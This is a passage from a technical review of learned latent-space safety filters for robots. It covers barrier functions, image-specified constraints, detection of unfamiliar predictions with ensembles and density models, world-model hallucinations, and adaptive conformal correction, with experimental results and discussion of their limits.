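The simulated car had to pass two round obstacles, and its task policy did so safely in 41 of 100 drives. With the gradient penalty, both a switching filter and LatentCBF kept every drive safe. LatentCBF changed the turn rate by 1.1 on average when it intervened, compared with 2.0 for switching, the 45% reduction that Nakamura and colleagues report. A switching filter without the gradient penalty averaged 1.5 and kept 97% of drives safe, so LatentCBF's reduction from that older design is 27%. These averages leave out the moments when the filter did nothing, so a filter that makes many small corrections could still alter the steering more in total.

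The task policy for the real arm was trained partly on deliberately unsafe demonstrations. Each filter was tested 20 times from each of three starting positions. The task policy acted unsafely from one, safely from another, and unpredictably from the third.

| Filter | Safe lifts, unsafe start | Safe lifts, safe start | Safe lifts, unpredictable start | Spills overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% |
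| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| LatentCBF without gradient penalty | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Overall, LatentCBF raised safe lifts from 38% to 80%. Without the gradient penalty, the barrier filter did no better than switching. Most of the gain came from the unsafe start, so its size depends on the mix of starts. From the unpredictable start, LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues explain that its corrections sometimes moved the arm to positions unlike those in the demonstrations, where the task policy could no longer finish the lift. LatentCBF had no spills in 60 trials, which is strong evidence of improvement but is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5% for this mix of starts.

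A separate test supports including task-policy rollouts in the training data. The arm repeated a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled. LatentCBF removed the dangerous part of the motion, so the arm slid the bag along the table. With a version trained without those rollouts, the arm moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

### A constraint given as an image

LatentCBF still enforces only one constraint. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes a barrier network that takes an obstacle's parameters as an extra input, so one network can cover many obstacles. This suits constraints that a few numbers can describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of what must not happen.

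Suppose a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table, and today none may end up in the left corner. The user provides a picture of chocolates in that corner, and the encoder turns it into a latent state z_c. AnySafe then computes the margin of the current latent state z as

l(z; z_c) = −sim(P(z), P(z_c))

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. P is the failure projector, a small network that maps latent states to vectors whose similarity should reflect closeness to failure. The margin is −1 when the scene matches the picture and rises as the two diverge. The failure set contains all states with a margin of at most δ, so a higher δ enlarges the set.

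Engineers train the projector on pairs of images with a similarity score. For a simulated car, the score depends on the distance between the car's positions in the two images. For the arm, it depends on where the objects lie in the picture. These labels contain more information than "safe" and "failed", but they are based on position, so the user can choose any position to forbid but not an entirely different kind of harm.

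Conformal calibration sets δ. For the car, two images match if their positions are within half a metre of each other, and δ is chosen so that at least 99.5% of new matching pairs should fall inside the failure set. The 99.5% bound is an average over random pairs, so the filter may miss many more failures for one awkward constraint image. Users can change δ without retraining. Subtracting δ from every margin lowers V by exactly δ everywhere, because minima, maxima and averages all shift by the same amount as their inputs. Comparing V with δ therefore gives the same unsafe set as retraining with the new margin. This assumes a perfectly learned V, and the calibration doesn't cover errors in V. With thresholds calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the same car filter kept average closest distances of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

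Training has to prepare the filter for constraints that nobody has chosen yet, so the program draws random images from the world model's data and uses some as starting points and some as constraints. The value network and the fallback policy receive both latent states, and reinforcement learning in imagination proceeds as before.

### What the flexibility costs

Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with filters for one fixed obstacle and with filters given the car's true position and heading. They tested the adjustable filters on 50 constraint images and ran each fallback policy from 250 safe starts.

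| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| True state, fixed obstacle | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| True state, any obstacle | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images, fixed obstacle, classifier | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Images, fixed obstacle, similarity | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe without projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |

AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as the fixed filter with a classifier. A fixed filter that used a similarity score instead had almost the same miss rate as AnySafe, so the loss seems to come from replacing the classifier. Letting the user move the obstacle added almost nothing to the miss rate. The difference in safe runs between AnySafe and the fixed filters is small enough to be due to chance. Filters given the true state did clearly better, so working from images reduced safety more than adjustability did here.

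On the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps toward forbidden regions. With AnySafe, objects came closer than the calibrated distance in fewer than 2% of states. They compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each for one region, and assigned every constraint image to one of the three. When the forbidden region lay between two of these regions, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. The fixed filters had no training on that region, so this comparison is a test of flexibility.

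### Distance in latent space and closeness to failure

Without the projector, AnySafe classified almost half of the unsafe states as safe. Training a world model does not make the distance between two latent states match the distance to a harm. Two images of the car in the same place but with different headings may have dissimilar latent states, although both show the same collision. On the arm, similarity between raw DINOv2 features was also too noisy to produce useful values. The projector worked from the same features, so they did contain the necessary information.

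The projector also discards information. When the value network and fallback policy received only projected vectors, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go. That explanation is convincing for the current state, but it explains less well why projecting only the constraint image also lowered safe runs, to 82.8%, since the heading in that image has no bearing on where the obstacle is. AnySafe uses the projector only for the margin and gives the other networks the full latent states.

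The finding is also relevant to LatentCBF, whose gradient penalty measures slopes along straight lines in the raw latent space. A margin that changes evenly along such a line may not change evenly as a real bag gets closer to spilling. The hardware results show that the margin was informative enough for that task, but it may be less so with encoders that arrange latent states differently.

### Choosing and adapting the encoder

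Engineers can also change the encoder. In *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, Yang and Sibai (2024) kept pretrained encoders frozen. In tests on recorded simulated accidents, the resulting filters were competitive with ones given the true state. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones, whose weights continue to change while the safety value function is trained.

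They ran 50 episodes per filter in three simulated tasks. A humanoid robot placed an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, a car seen from above avoided two obstacles, and another car with an onboard camera drove to a goal among hazards. The table gives the average number of failed states per episode, with results for the frozen encoder before the arrow and for the fine-tuned one after it. VC-1 and R3M are encoders designed for robotics, and ResNet-50 is an older image classifier.

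| Encoder | Humanoid | Car from above | Car with onboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per image | 1.28 → 0.42 | 4.96 → 0.60 | 48.6 → 30.7 |
| DINOv2, all patch vectors | 3.52 → 4.62 | 9.80 → 2.58 | 57.7 → 35.8 |
| VC-1 | 4.76 → 1.74 | 8.92 → 7.26 | 53.5 → 19.4 |
| R3M | 1.88 → 0.44 | 8.44 → 7.90 | 73.4 → 48.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40 → 5.30 | 8.76 → 5.50 | 54.8 → 19.7 |
| Trained with the world model | 3.82 → 8.10 | 4.66 → 4.50 | 48.3 → 35.7 |
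| Trained from scratch with the filter | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.0 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.1 |

Fine-tuning reduced failures in 16 of 18 comparisons, and DINOv2's single vector was the most consistent choice. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the full set of patch vectors, with about 75,000 numbers, is too large to learn a value function from. LatentCBF avoids this problem by averaging the patch vectors first.

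Filters that reduced failures sometimes also kept the car from reaching its goal. The car with the onboard camera reached its goal in every episode without a filter, but in only 6% to 32% of episodes with a fine-tuned one, so part of the drop in failures may come from cars that stopped making progress. A better failure classifier also did not always produce a safer filter. In the same task, margins from the patch vectors correlated slightly better with the true danger than margins from the single vector (0.93 against 0.90), but the resulting filter had more failures.

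Fine-tuning also changes the latent states, so filters that rely on imagination need their transition model retrained. Whether imagination helped depended on the encoder. For the humanoid with frozen patch vectors, checking the predicted next state reduced failures per episode from 3.52 with Q alone to 1.86. With R3M, the same check increased failures from 1.88 to 8.14 because the world model predicted R3M's features poorly.

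### Constraint images unlike the training data

Agrawal and colleagues state that AnySafe adapts only to images seen in the world model's training. A user could still supply an unfamiliar picture, such as one of broken glass on the chocolate table. The projector would produce a vector for it, and cosine similarity would return an ordinary-looking score. If the vector resembled no familiar scene, the failure set could be empty in practice and the filter would never intervene. If it resembled many, the robot could hardly move. The filter might also keep chocolates away from the spot where the glass lies, because the projector had learned only about position. The user couldn't tell from the score which of these had happened, and the conformal bound doesn't apply, because calibration used familiar images.

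One ablation shows that variety in the training constraints matters. When Agrawal and colleagues trained with only nine representative constraints and matched each new image to the nearest of them, the share of unsafe states judged safe rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. Because this ablation measures the effect of replacing a new constraint with a familiar one, it does not show how well the method handles constraints very different from those in training.

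Constraints given in words provide more direct evidence. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter on embeddings from a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes images and an instruction. The filter learned constraints such as "avoid the milk box" for three objects. In a simulated grasping task, when the controller steered toward an object, the arm hit it in 26% of runs if the instruction forbade contact and in 74% if the instruction didn't mention the object. For objects that weren't in the filter's training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made little difference. In a wiping task, collisions with the forbidden object rose from 38% to 56%.

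These were mild tests, since the type of constraint stayed the same and the underlying vision-language model had probably met such objects before. Training on new types of harm would also require a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as labelers. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of safe scenes but only 56% of failures, so they calculated the margins from the simulator's true distances.

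## Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The filters in the previous sections need examples of the harm they prevent, and nobody can record every way a tower of blocks might fall. Another approach keeps the robot in situations that resemble its training data, where its learned models are more reliable, and treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous.

### Staying near the data

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to robots that improve by repeating a task. An encoder compresses each camera image to 32 numbers, and a classifier estimates from these whether the robot has reached its goal from such a state before. States that score high enough form the latent space safe set, and they count as safe because the robot could finish the task from them as it did earlier. At every step, the robot uses a world model to plan short sequences of actions, discards those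 that don't end in the safe set and carries out the first action of the best remaining plan. It can therefore try new movements as long as the model predicts that it can return to familiar states. A separate classifier, trained on recorded violations, rules out plans that hit an obstacle.

The safe set helped the robot finish its task more than it reduced violations. When a simulated robot had to push three blocks in turn, it succeeded in 65% of training runs with the safe set and 37% without it. Violations fell from 12.2% to 10.7%, a difference within the variation between repeated experiments.

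In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) used a density model to measure the familiarity of physical states and actions, instead of images. A density model is a network that estimates how common a combination of state and action is in the training data. Allowing every action above a minimum density can still lead the robot into unfamiliar states. Suppose the minimum is 0.1. One action has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where every further action has a density of 0.01. Another has a density of 0.2 and leads to states where the robot can stay at 0.2. The rule allows both, although the first leaves the robot with only unfamiliar actions. Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem. For any planning length, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset in which the robot runs out of familiar actions just after the plan ends.

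They solve it by applying the logic of reachability to density. Let E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), where P is the density, so that E is large for unfamiliar combinations. Their function G satisfies

G(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), γ min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

This is the equation for the safety value function with the signs reversed. Without the discount, G is the unfamiliarity of the least familiar moment the robot will have to go through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. In the example, the first action gets −log 0.01 = 4.6 and the second gets −log 0.2 = 1.6. The limit is −log 0.1 = 2.3, so only the second action passes.

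If G is exact and undiscounted, a robot that starts within the limit can stay within it forever. Discounting weakens this guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, the guaranteed density 100 steps later is about 0.002, even if the networks make no errors. The limit is also hard to choose. A simulated one-legged robot fell over when the limit was loose and hopped to its goal when it was moderate. Under a strict limit it stood still, which kept it close to the data but didn't get it to the goal. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) still builds on these models and uses them to filter imagined trajectories.

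In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to camera images, using only safe demonstrations. A barrier function also needs unsafe examples, so they generated some. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrators, drew random actions and kept those the network rated as unlikely. A learned model then predicted the latent state one step after each unlikely action, and they used these states as the unsafe examples. They trained the barrier function to be positive on demonstrated states and negative on generated ones, and to satisfy the barrier inequality for the demonstrated actions.

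In their driving test, a simulated car moved through a corridor with four sharp turns while its controller only drove straight ahead. The car spent 81% of the time in collision without a filter and 1.6% with the barrier function. A filter that blocked unlikely actions reduced this to 8.8% at its strictest setting, but it altered the controls much more than the barrier function did. Another filter blocked actions for which the predictions of several dynamics models disagreed, and the car still spent at least 79% of the time in collision. That filter checked only one step ahead, so by the time the predictions disagreed, there may have been no acceptable action left. Whenever none of 200 sampled actions met its limit, it let the original command through.

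The barrier function has no guarantee either, because training encourages its conditions only at individual data points. It also depends on the demonstrators never having entered a state from which failure was unavoidable.

### A predicted jump to safety

These methods judge whether a state or an action resembles the training data. When a filter relies on a world model, the future states it judges are predictions, and an incorrect prediction can still resemble that data. For example, when a simulated car in Seo and colleagues' experiment drove into a forbidden region missing from the training data, the world model predicted a jump to safety.

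A likely reason is that the transition model has only learned to predict latent states of familiar scenes, so it tends to predict a familiar scene even when its input is unfamiliar. *MEND* (2026) calls a prediction a latent hallucination if the environment's rules don't allow the predicted state to come next, for instance if a robot passes through a wall.

The latent state after the jump looks normal on its own. It represents a car on open ground, so the failure classifier gives it a positive margin, and a density model finds many similar states in the data. But the car could not have got there in one step, because it drives at one metre per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so it can move only 5 centimetres per step. To detect the error, a monitor has to check the predicted state against the state and action that produced it.

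The safe set of Wilcox and colleagues would have the same weakness, since a plan ending in such a jump would appear to return to familiar states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) keeps its planner inside an ellipsoid of familiar latent states, sized using held-out data. That constraint supports the assumptions behind the system's calibration, but on its own it wouldn't catch a jump from one familiar state to another.

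Hallucinations also distort the safety value function, because it learns from imagined rollouts. If the car seems to escape whenever it enters the unseen region in these rollouts, the states just outside that region get high values, and the filter lets the car approach it.

### Measuring disagreement between predictors

Seo and colleagues call their solution UNISafe. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. They used ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. The networks train on the same recordings but start from different random weights, so disagreement between their predictions points to a lack of data. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the predicted state and whose variance is the estimated randomness in the outcome.

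The disagreement score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where K is the number of networks and H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The version used here is H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions. The first term measures the total spread, from both randomness and disagreement. Subtracting the second removes the spread that each network already expected, so what remains is mostly epistemic uncertainty.

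Suppose two networks predict a single number and their means differ by 1. If both predict a standard deviation of 1, their distributions overlap heavily and u is about 0.12. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.1, the distributions hardly overlap and u is about 0.69, the highest possible score for two networks. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so that variance alone cannot be used to distinguish ordinary randomness from missing data.

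The ensemble is separate from the world model. In a recurrent world model, the encoder and transition model are trained together, so an ensemble of transition models would have to predict latent states that keep changing during training. Seo and colleagues tried such an ensemble and got less accurate filters. Their separate networks are also smaller and faster, but their uncertainty may not exactly match where the world model is wrong.

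### A threshold from whole runs

A threshold ε separates familiar transitions from unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues have no labeled unfamiliar transitions to calibrate it on, so they use whole held-out runs of the same kind as the training data.

For the real robot, they held out 30 runs and found the score that only 10% of the steps in each run exceeded. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 scores. If a new run is exchangeable with the old ones, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of its steps will score above ε. A familiar run of 300 steps could therefore have 30 false alarms and still satisfy the bound.

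Using the highest score in each run would give a stronger guarantee: no false alarms in at least 90% of familiar runs. But ensemble scores are noisy, and a single spike in each run would raise the threshold so much that many unfamiliar transitions would fall below it. The true share of runs that meet the bound also varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for 30 runs and about 1 point for the 500 runs held out for the car.

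### Adding unfamiliarity to the margin

UNISafe combines the failure classifier's margin l(z) with the disagreement score:

l̃(z, u) = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a prediction with a classifier margin of 0.9 and a disagreement of 1.4 gets min{0.9, −0.4} = −0.4. The scene looks safe by its classifier margin, but the prediction counts as a failure because the disagreement between the networks exceeds ε.

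Seo and colleagues then solve the reachability equation with l̃ in place of l. This corrects the car's imagined escape if the jump produces a high disagreement score, because the margin is then negative at the jump. The safety value keeps the worst margin along the way, so landing somewhere safe can't cancel it out. The filter also looks ahead, unlike the one-step ensemble filter in the corridor test. A state gets a negative value if every way forward leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar transition, and the fallback policy learns to turn away before reaching such a state.

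During operation, the fallback policy takes over if the task policy's action has a disagreement score above ε or leads to a state with a low safety value. Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot stops and asks for human help when the fallback action is itself unfamiliar. When they changed the colour of the block that a real robot had to grasp, the disagreement scores stayed low and the filter kept working, but the robot stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

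### Results with the simulated car

In the first test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the forbidden area, so the filter had to infer danger entirely from unfamiliarity. Seo and colleagues compared several ways of measuring unfamiliarity and used the same held-out drives to set a threshold for each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

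| Score | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi disagreement | 4.9% | 6.9% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Variance of the networks' means | 2.8% | 11.2% | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Density of latent state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 0.92 | 76.9% |
| Largest randomness any network expects | 11.9% | 21.5% | 0.83 | 79.0% |
| Density of latent state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 0.77 | 64.0% |

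The density of predicted latent states missed almost half of the unsafe states, as we would expect from the jumping car. Including the action made a large difference. The Jensen–Rényi score was only slightly more accurate than the variance of the means, probably because this car's movements involve little randomness.

The filter's accuracy depended strongly on its threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered balanced accuracy to 0.71, because the filter classified 56% of unsafe states as safe. Lowering it by 0.3 gave a balanced accuracy of 0.90, and the filter blocked more safe states.

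The second test used a round obstacle. The data included 1,000 drives by an expert driver that never entered the unsafe set, and Seo and colleagues added varying numbers of random drives, some of which ended in a collision. The table compares the balanced accuracy of UNISafe with that of a plain latent safety filter, which uses only the failure classifier.

| Random drives added | Plain filter | UNISafe |
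|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any random drives, the plain filter did no better than guessing. With 500, UNISafe had no advantage over it. Disagreement is thus most useful as a substitute for missing examples of danger. With 50 random drives, the two fallback policies were about equally safe across all starting positions (97% for UNISafe and 98% for the plain filter), but in 181 difficult starts with the car facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept 82% of drives safe and the plain filter kept 63%.

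In this task, a car that avoids the obstacle may leave the camera's view, which is safe but unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position from the simulator to switch off UNISafe's penalty there. A real robot would not have that information, so its filter might treat a successful escape as a failure.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The experiment used a DreamerV3 agent as the task policy and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

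| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on safe data only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it intervened in more than a third of all steps. Much of the improvement came from runs in which the arm avoided harm but didn't finish the task. Compared with the filter trained only on safe data, UNISafe had a failure rate 8 percentage points lower, a rate of unfinished runs 7 points higher, and nearly the same success rate. That filter was also trained on only 1,500 runs, half as many as UNISafe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of failure examples.

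The version based on the variance of means failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. It also left 28% of tasks unfinished. It can't distinguish randomness from a lack of data, so it blocked many transitions that were merely noisy. The Jensen–Rényi score made a clear difference here, though it barely mattered for the car.

How much UNISafe slows the robot depends on the task policy. With a policy trained by imitation, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% of runs but increased unfinished tasks from 4% to 28%. The plain filter increased that policy's failures to 51%.

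Seo and colleagues also tested a milder use of uncertainty, deducting some of a task policy's reward for uncertain transitions during training. This policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced that to 26%, with a third of the tasks unfinished. One likely reason for the policy's high failure rate is that reward gained elsewhere can outweigh the deduction.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without knocking it down. The training data consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold to compensate for its inflated safety values.

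This is the strongest result for UNISafe, but every replayed sequence was dangerous, so a filter that froze the arm immediately would have scored perfectly. UNISafe intervened in only 19% of steps, and a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks carefully. The replays don't show how often UNISafe would stop a good player from finishing a move. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement every time.

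### What the calibration does and doesn't bound

UNISafe calibrates its threshold only on familiar runs, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because calibration can't ensure that a score rises when predictions go wrong. In the car results, every score in the first table had a threshold from the same held-out drives, yet the share of unsafe states that passed ranged from 3% to 44%.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, show one way a score can fail to rise. They trained a world model on recordings of a simulated car driving past an obstacle without colliding. Near the obstacle, the recordings contain only the few steering commands that avoid it, so the model learned little about how steering changes the outcome there. When Yu and colleagues tried other commands, the predictions barely changed and still resembled recorded transitions. A score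 based on distance to the recorded data stayed below its threshold on average, however far the steering departed from the recorded commands. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as the steering became more unusual.

They also prove that this can happen whenever a model responds too weakly to actions. Suppose that changing an action by 1 moves the true next latent state by at least 1 but the predicted one by at most 0.1. If the prediction for the original action was exact, the error for the new action is at least 0.9. If the score can rise no faster than the predicted state moves, it rises by at most 0.1. So if the original action scored more than 0.1 below the threshold, the new action also scores below it, despite the large error. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise weak responses to actions during training, in regions with plenty of data. This made unfamiliar actions easier to detect,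 but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for them.

Seo and colleagues claim a statistical assurance only for the detector of unfamiliar transitions, not for the whole filter, which also contains a learned value function and fallback policy. They assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears later. The ensemble's Gaussian predictions may also fit poorly when an action has several distinct outcomes, such as a block staying up or falling.

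They also acknowledge that although UNISafe separates randomness from a lack of data when it measures disagreement, its safety values still reflect average outcomes, so an action with a small chance of disaster can pass. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with a method called LUCID, which trains an additional network to shift each prediction toward the worst outcome that is still plausible, then computes safety values from the shifted predictions. LUCID uses familiarity differently, to keep these shifts plausible. Training penalizes the network for choosing unfamiliar latent states, because it could otherwise produce impossible disasters and make the filter block nearly everything. With a simulated car that randomly reversed its steering, LUCID reduced failures from 11.4% to 3.8% compared with a filter based on average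 outcomes. In safety filtering on a real arm, it reduced them from 44% to 13%.

The prediction for a familiar transition can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues note that world models can be imprecise or biased even where data are available. If all the networks in the ensemble make the same error, they agree, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. The error can then be detected only after the robot acts, by comparing the prediction with what the robot observes, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes.

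## Correcting the filter from observed prediction errors

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal build a safety filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one observed a step later and becomes more cautious as the gap grows.

### How wrong current world models are

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven video world models with real recordings. In 335 episodes, human hands and two kinds of robot picked fruit, hung up towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model received the first image of an episode and the recorded movements, and generated a video of what would follow. In one episode, the real gripper closed without the fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

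For one of the robots, Duan and colleagues compared videos generated by five models with written descriptions of each real outcome, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Depending on the model, the videos matched between 51% and 73% of these descriptions in the first 30 seconds, and between 33% and 60% over whole episodes of about two minutes. All the models predicted the movement of the robot's arm better than that of the objects. One model, Cosmos 3, scored 89 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45 for the position of the objects. This is a problem for safety filters, because spills and toppled vases depend on how objects move.

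These tests are harsher than ordinary filtering in one respect, because the models had to predict two minutes of video without seeing a new image, whereas a latent safety filter encodes a new image at every step. The scores also don't separate failures shown as successes from successes shown as failures. The fruit example shows that the first error, which is the dangerous one, occurs, but not how often.

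In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) attribute such errors mainly to gaps in the training data. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The second measures how much a prediction changes while the model refines it, and the third compares predictions generated from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the predicted video was about 0.8 in absolute value.

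They also used the round-trip signal to choose what new data to collect, running the plans for which the model's predictions looked least reliable. With 50 such runs for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, the average task score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The same amount of data from expert policies or human players gave a score of 0.36. This supports their view that more varied data can prevent many errors, at least in simulation.

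But all three signals depend only on the model's inputs and output, so they can't reveal a slippery floor that looks like a dry one.

### A car that moves faster than predicted

Cao and Bansal test this case with a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. If the car normally covers 5 centimetres per step, it covers 7.5 in the zone, but every network trained on the normal-speed runs still predicts 5. The networks' predictions agree, but they are all 2.5 centimetres short.

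The disagreement score that Seo and colleagues use to detect unfamiliar transitions therefore stayed low. It did not differ noticeably between positions inside and outside the zone, and in the example run it stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Disagreement between the networks can also miss errors when the dynamics haven't changed. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that, in recurrent world models, disagreement reflects local uncertainty but not the error that builds up over a long imagined rollout. The rollouts drift toward latent states with plenty of training data, where disagreement falls again even as the predicted future moves further from the real one.

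### Checking the value function against its training target

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust a filter during operation with a method called ACoFi. It checks the safety value function instead of the world model. After each action, the robot encodes the new image as a latent state z′ and computes

R = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), V(z′) }

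This was the training target for Q(z, a), the learned safety value of action a. If Q was higher than R, the filter overestimated the safety of the action. ACoFi records the overestimate, max{Q − R, 0}, and sets an allowance q from the overestimates so far. The task policy's next action must then have a Q above

q + γε + (1 − γ) l(z)

where ε is a small fixed safety allowance. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 2, the threshold is 0.14 if q is zero and 0.44 if q is 0.3. A filter that has recently been too optimistic thus demands more of the next action.

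Adaptive conformal inference determines how high q should be. At step t, q is the value that a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded overestimates doesn't exceed. After each step, the level changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the newest overestimate was larger than q (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The engineer accepts a share α of misses, and λ controls how fast the level adapts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each other step raises it by 0.01, so the level stays steady when one step in five is a miss. More frequent misses lower it, which makes q larger. If the level falls far enough, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy has to act.

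The long-run share of misses approaches α for any data, because a sustained excess of misses would lower the level until q became infinite and no further misses could occur.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car with random disturbances that were absent from training. The table gives the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was 0.1 or lower. Each average covers 16 runs of about 600 steps.

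| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. ACoFi used the fallback policy in 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold. In a harder driving task, again with α = 0.2, ACoFi reduced the number of steps with a negative safety value from 140 to 36 per 1,000. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one, so most of the loss in performance came from using any filter.

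These are clear improvements over a fixed threshold, but the learned value function was both the filter and the measure of success, and the table doesn't count collisions. The guarantee has the same limitation, because it bounds how often the learned value falls below its predicted limit, whether or not that value is correct.

The disturbances also differed from the slippery zone because they were random and centred on the training conditions, so the car's average speed was still the one the value function had learned. In the slippery zone, the car is always too fast. When it entered the zone in the test by Cao and Bansal, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because R was at least as high as Q. The calculation of R uses the new image but evaluates it with a value function trained for the old speed. Q and R can therefore agree while both are wrong about the real car.

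### Searching around the predicted state

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. Before each action, the world model predicts the next latent state, ẑₜ. After the action, the encoder computes the latent state zₜ with the help of the new image. The error is the distance between them,

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The filter stores the observed prediction errors and uses adaptive conformal inference to turn them into a radius. It then predicts where the task policy's next action would lead and considers every latent state within that radius of the prediction. The filter allows the action only if the lowest safety value among these states is above a threshold.

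Suppose a robot has recorded 19 errors (0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95), and α and αₜ are both 0.2. The radius is the error at position (19 + 1)(1 − 0.2) = 16 in ascending order, which is 0.80. The robot then enters a slippery zone where every error is 2.0. With λ = 0.05 and positions rounded up, the radius changes as follows.

| Step | Radius before | Observed error | New level αₜ₊₁ | Radius for the next step |
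|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

The radius hardly changes after the first large error, but it covers errors of that size after the second. If the robot then leaves the zone and its errors fall below 0.95 again, the radius drops below 1 after three steps.

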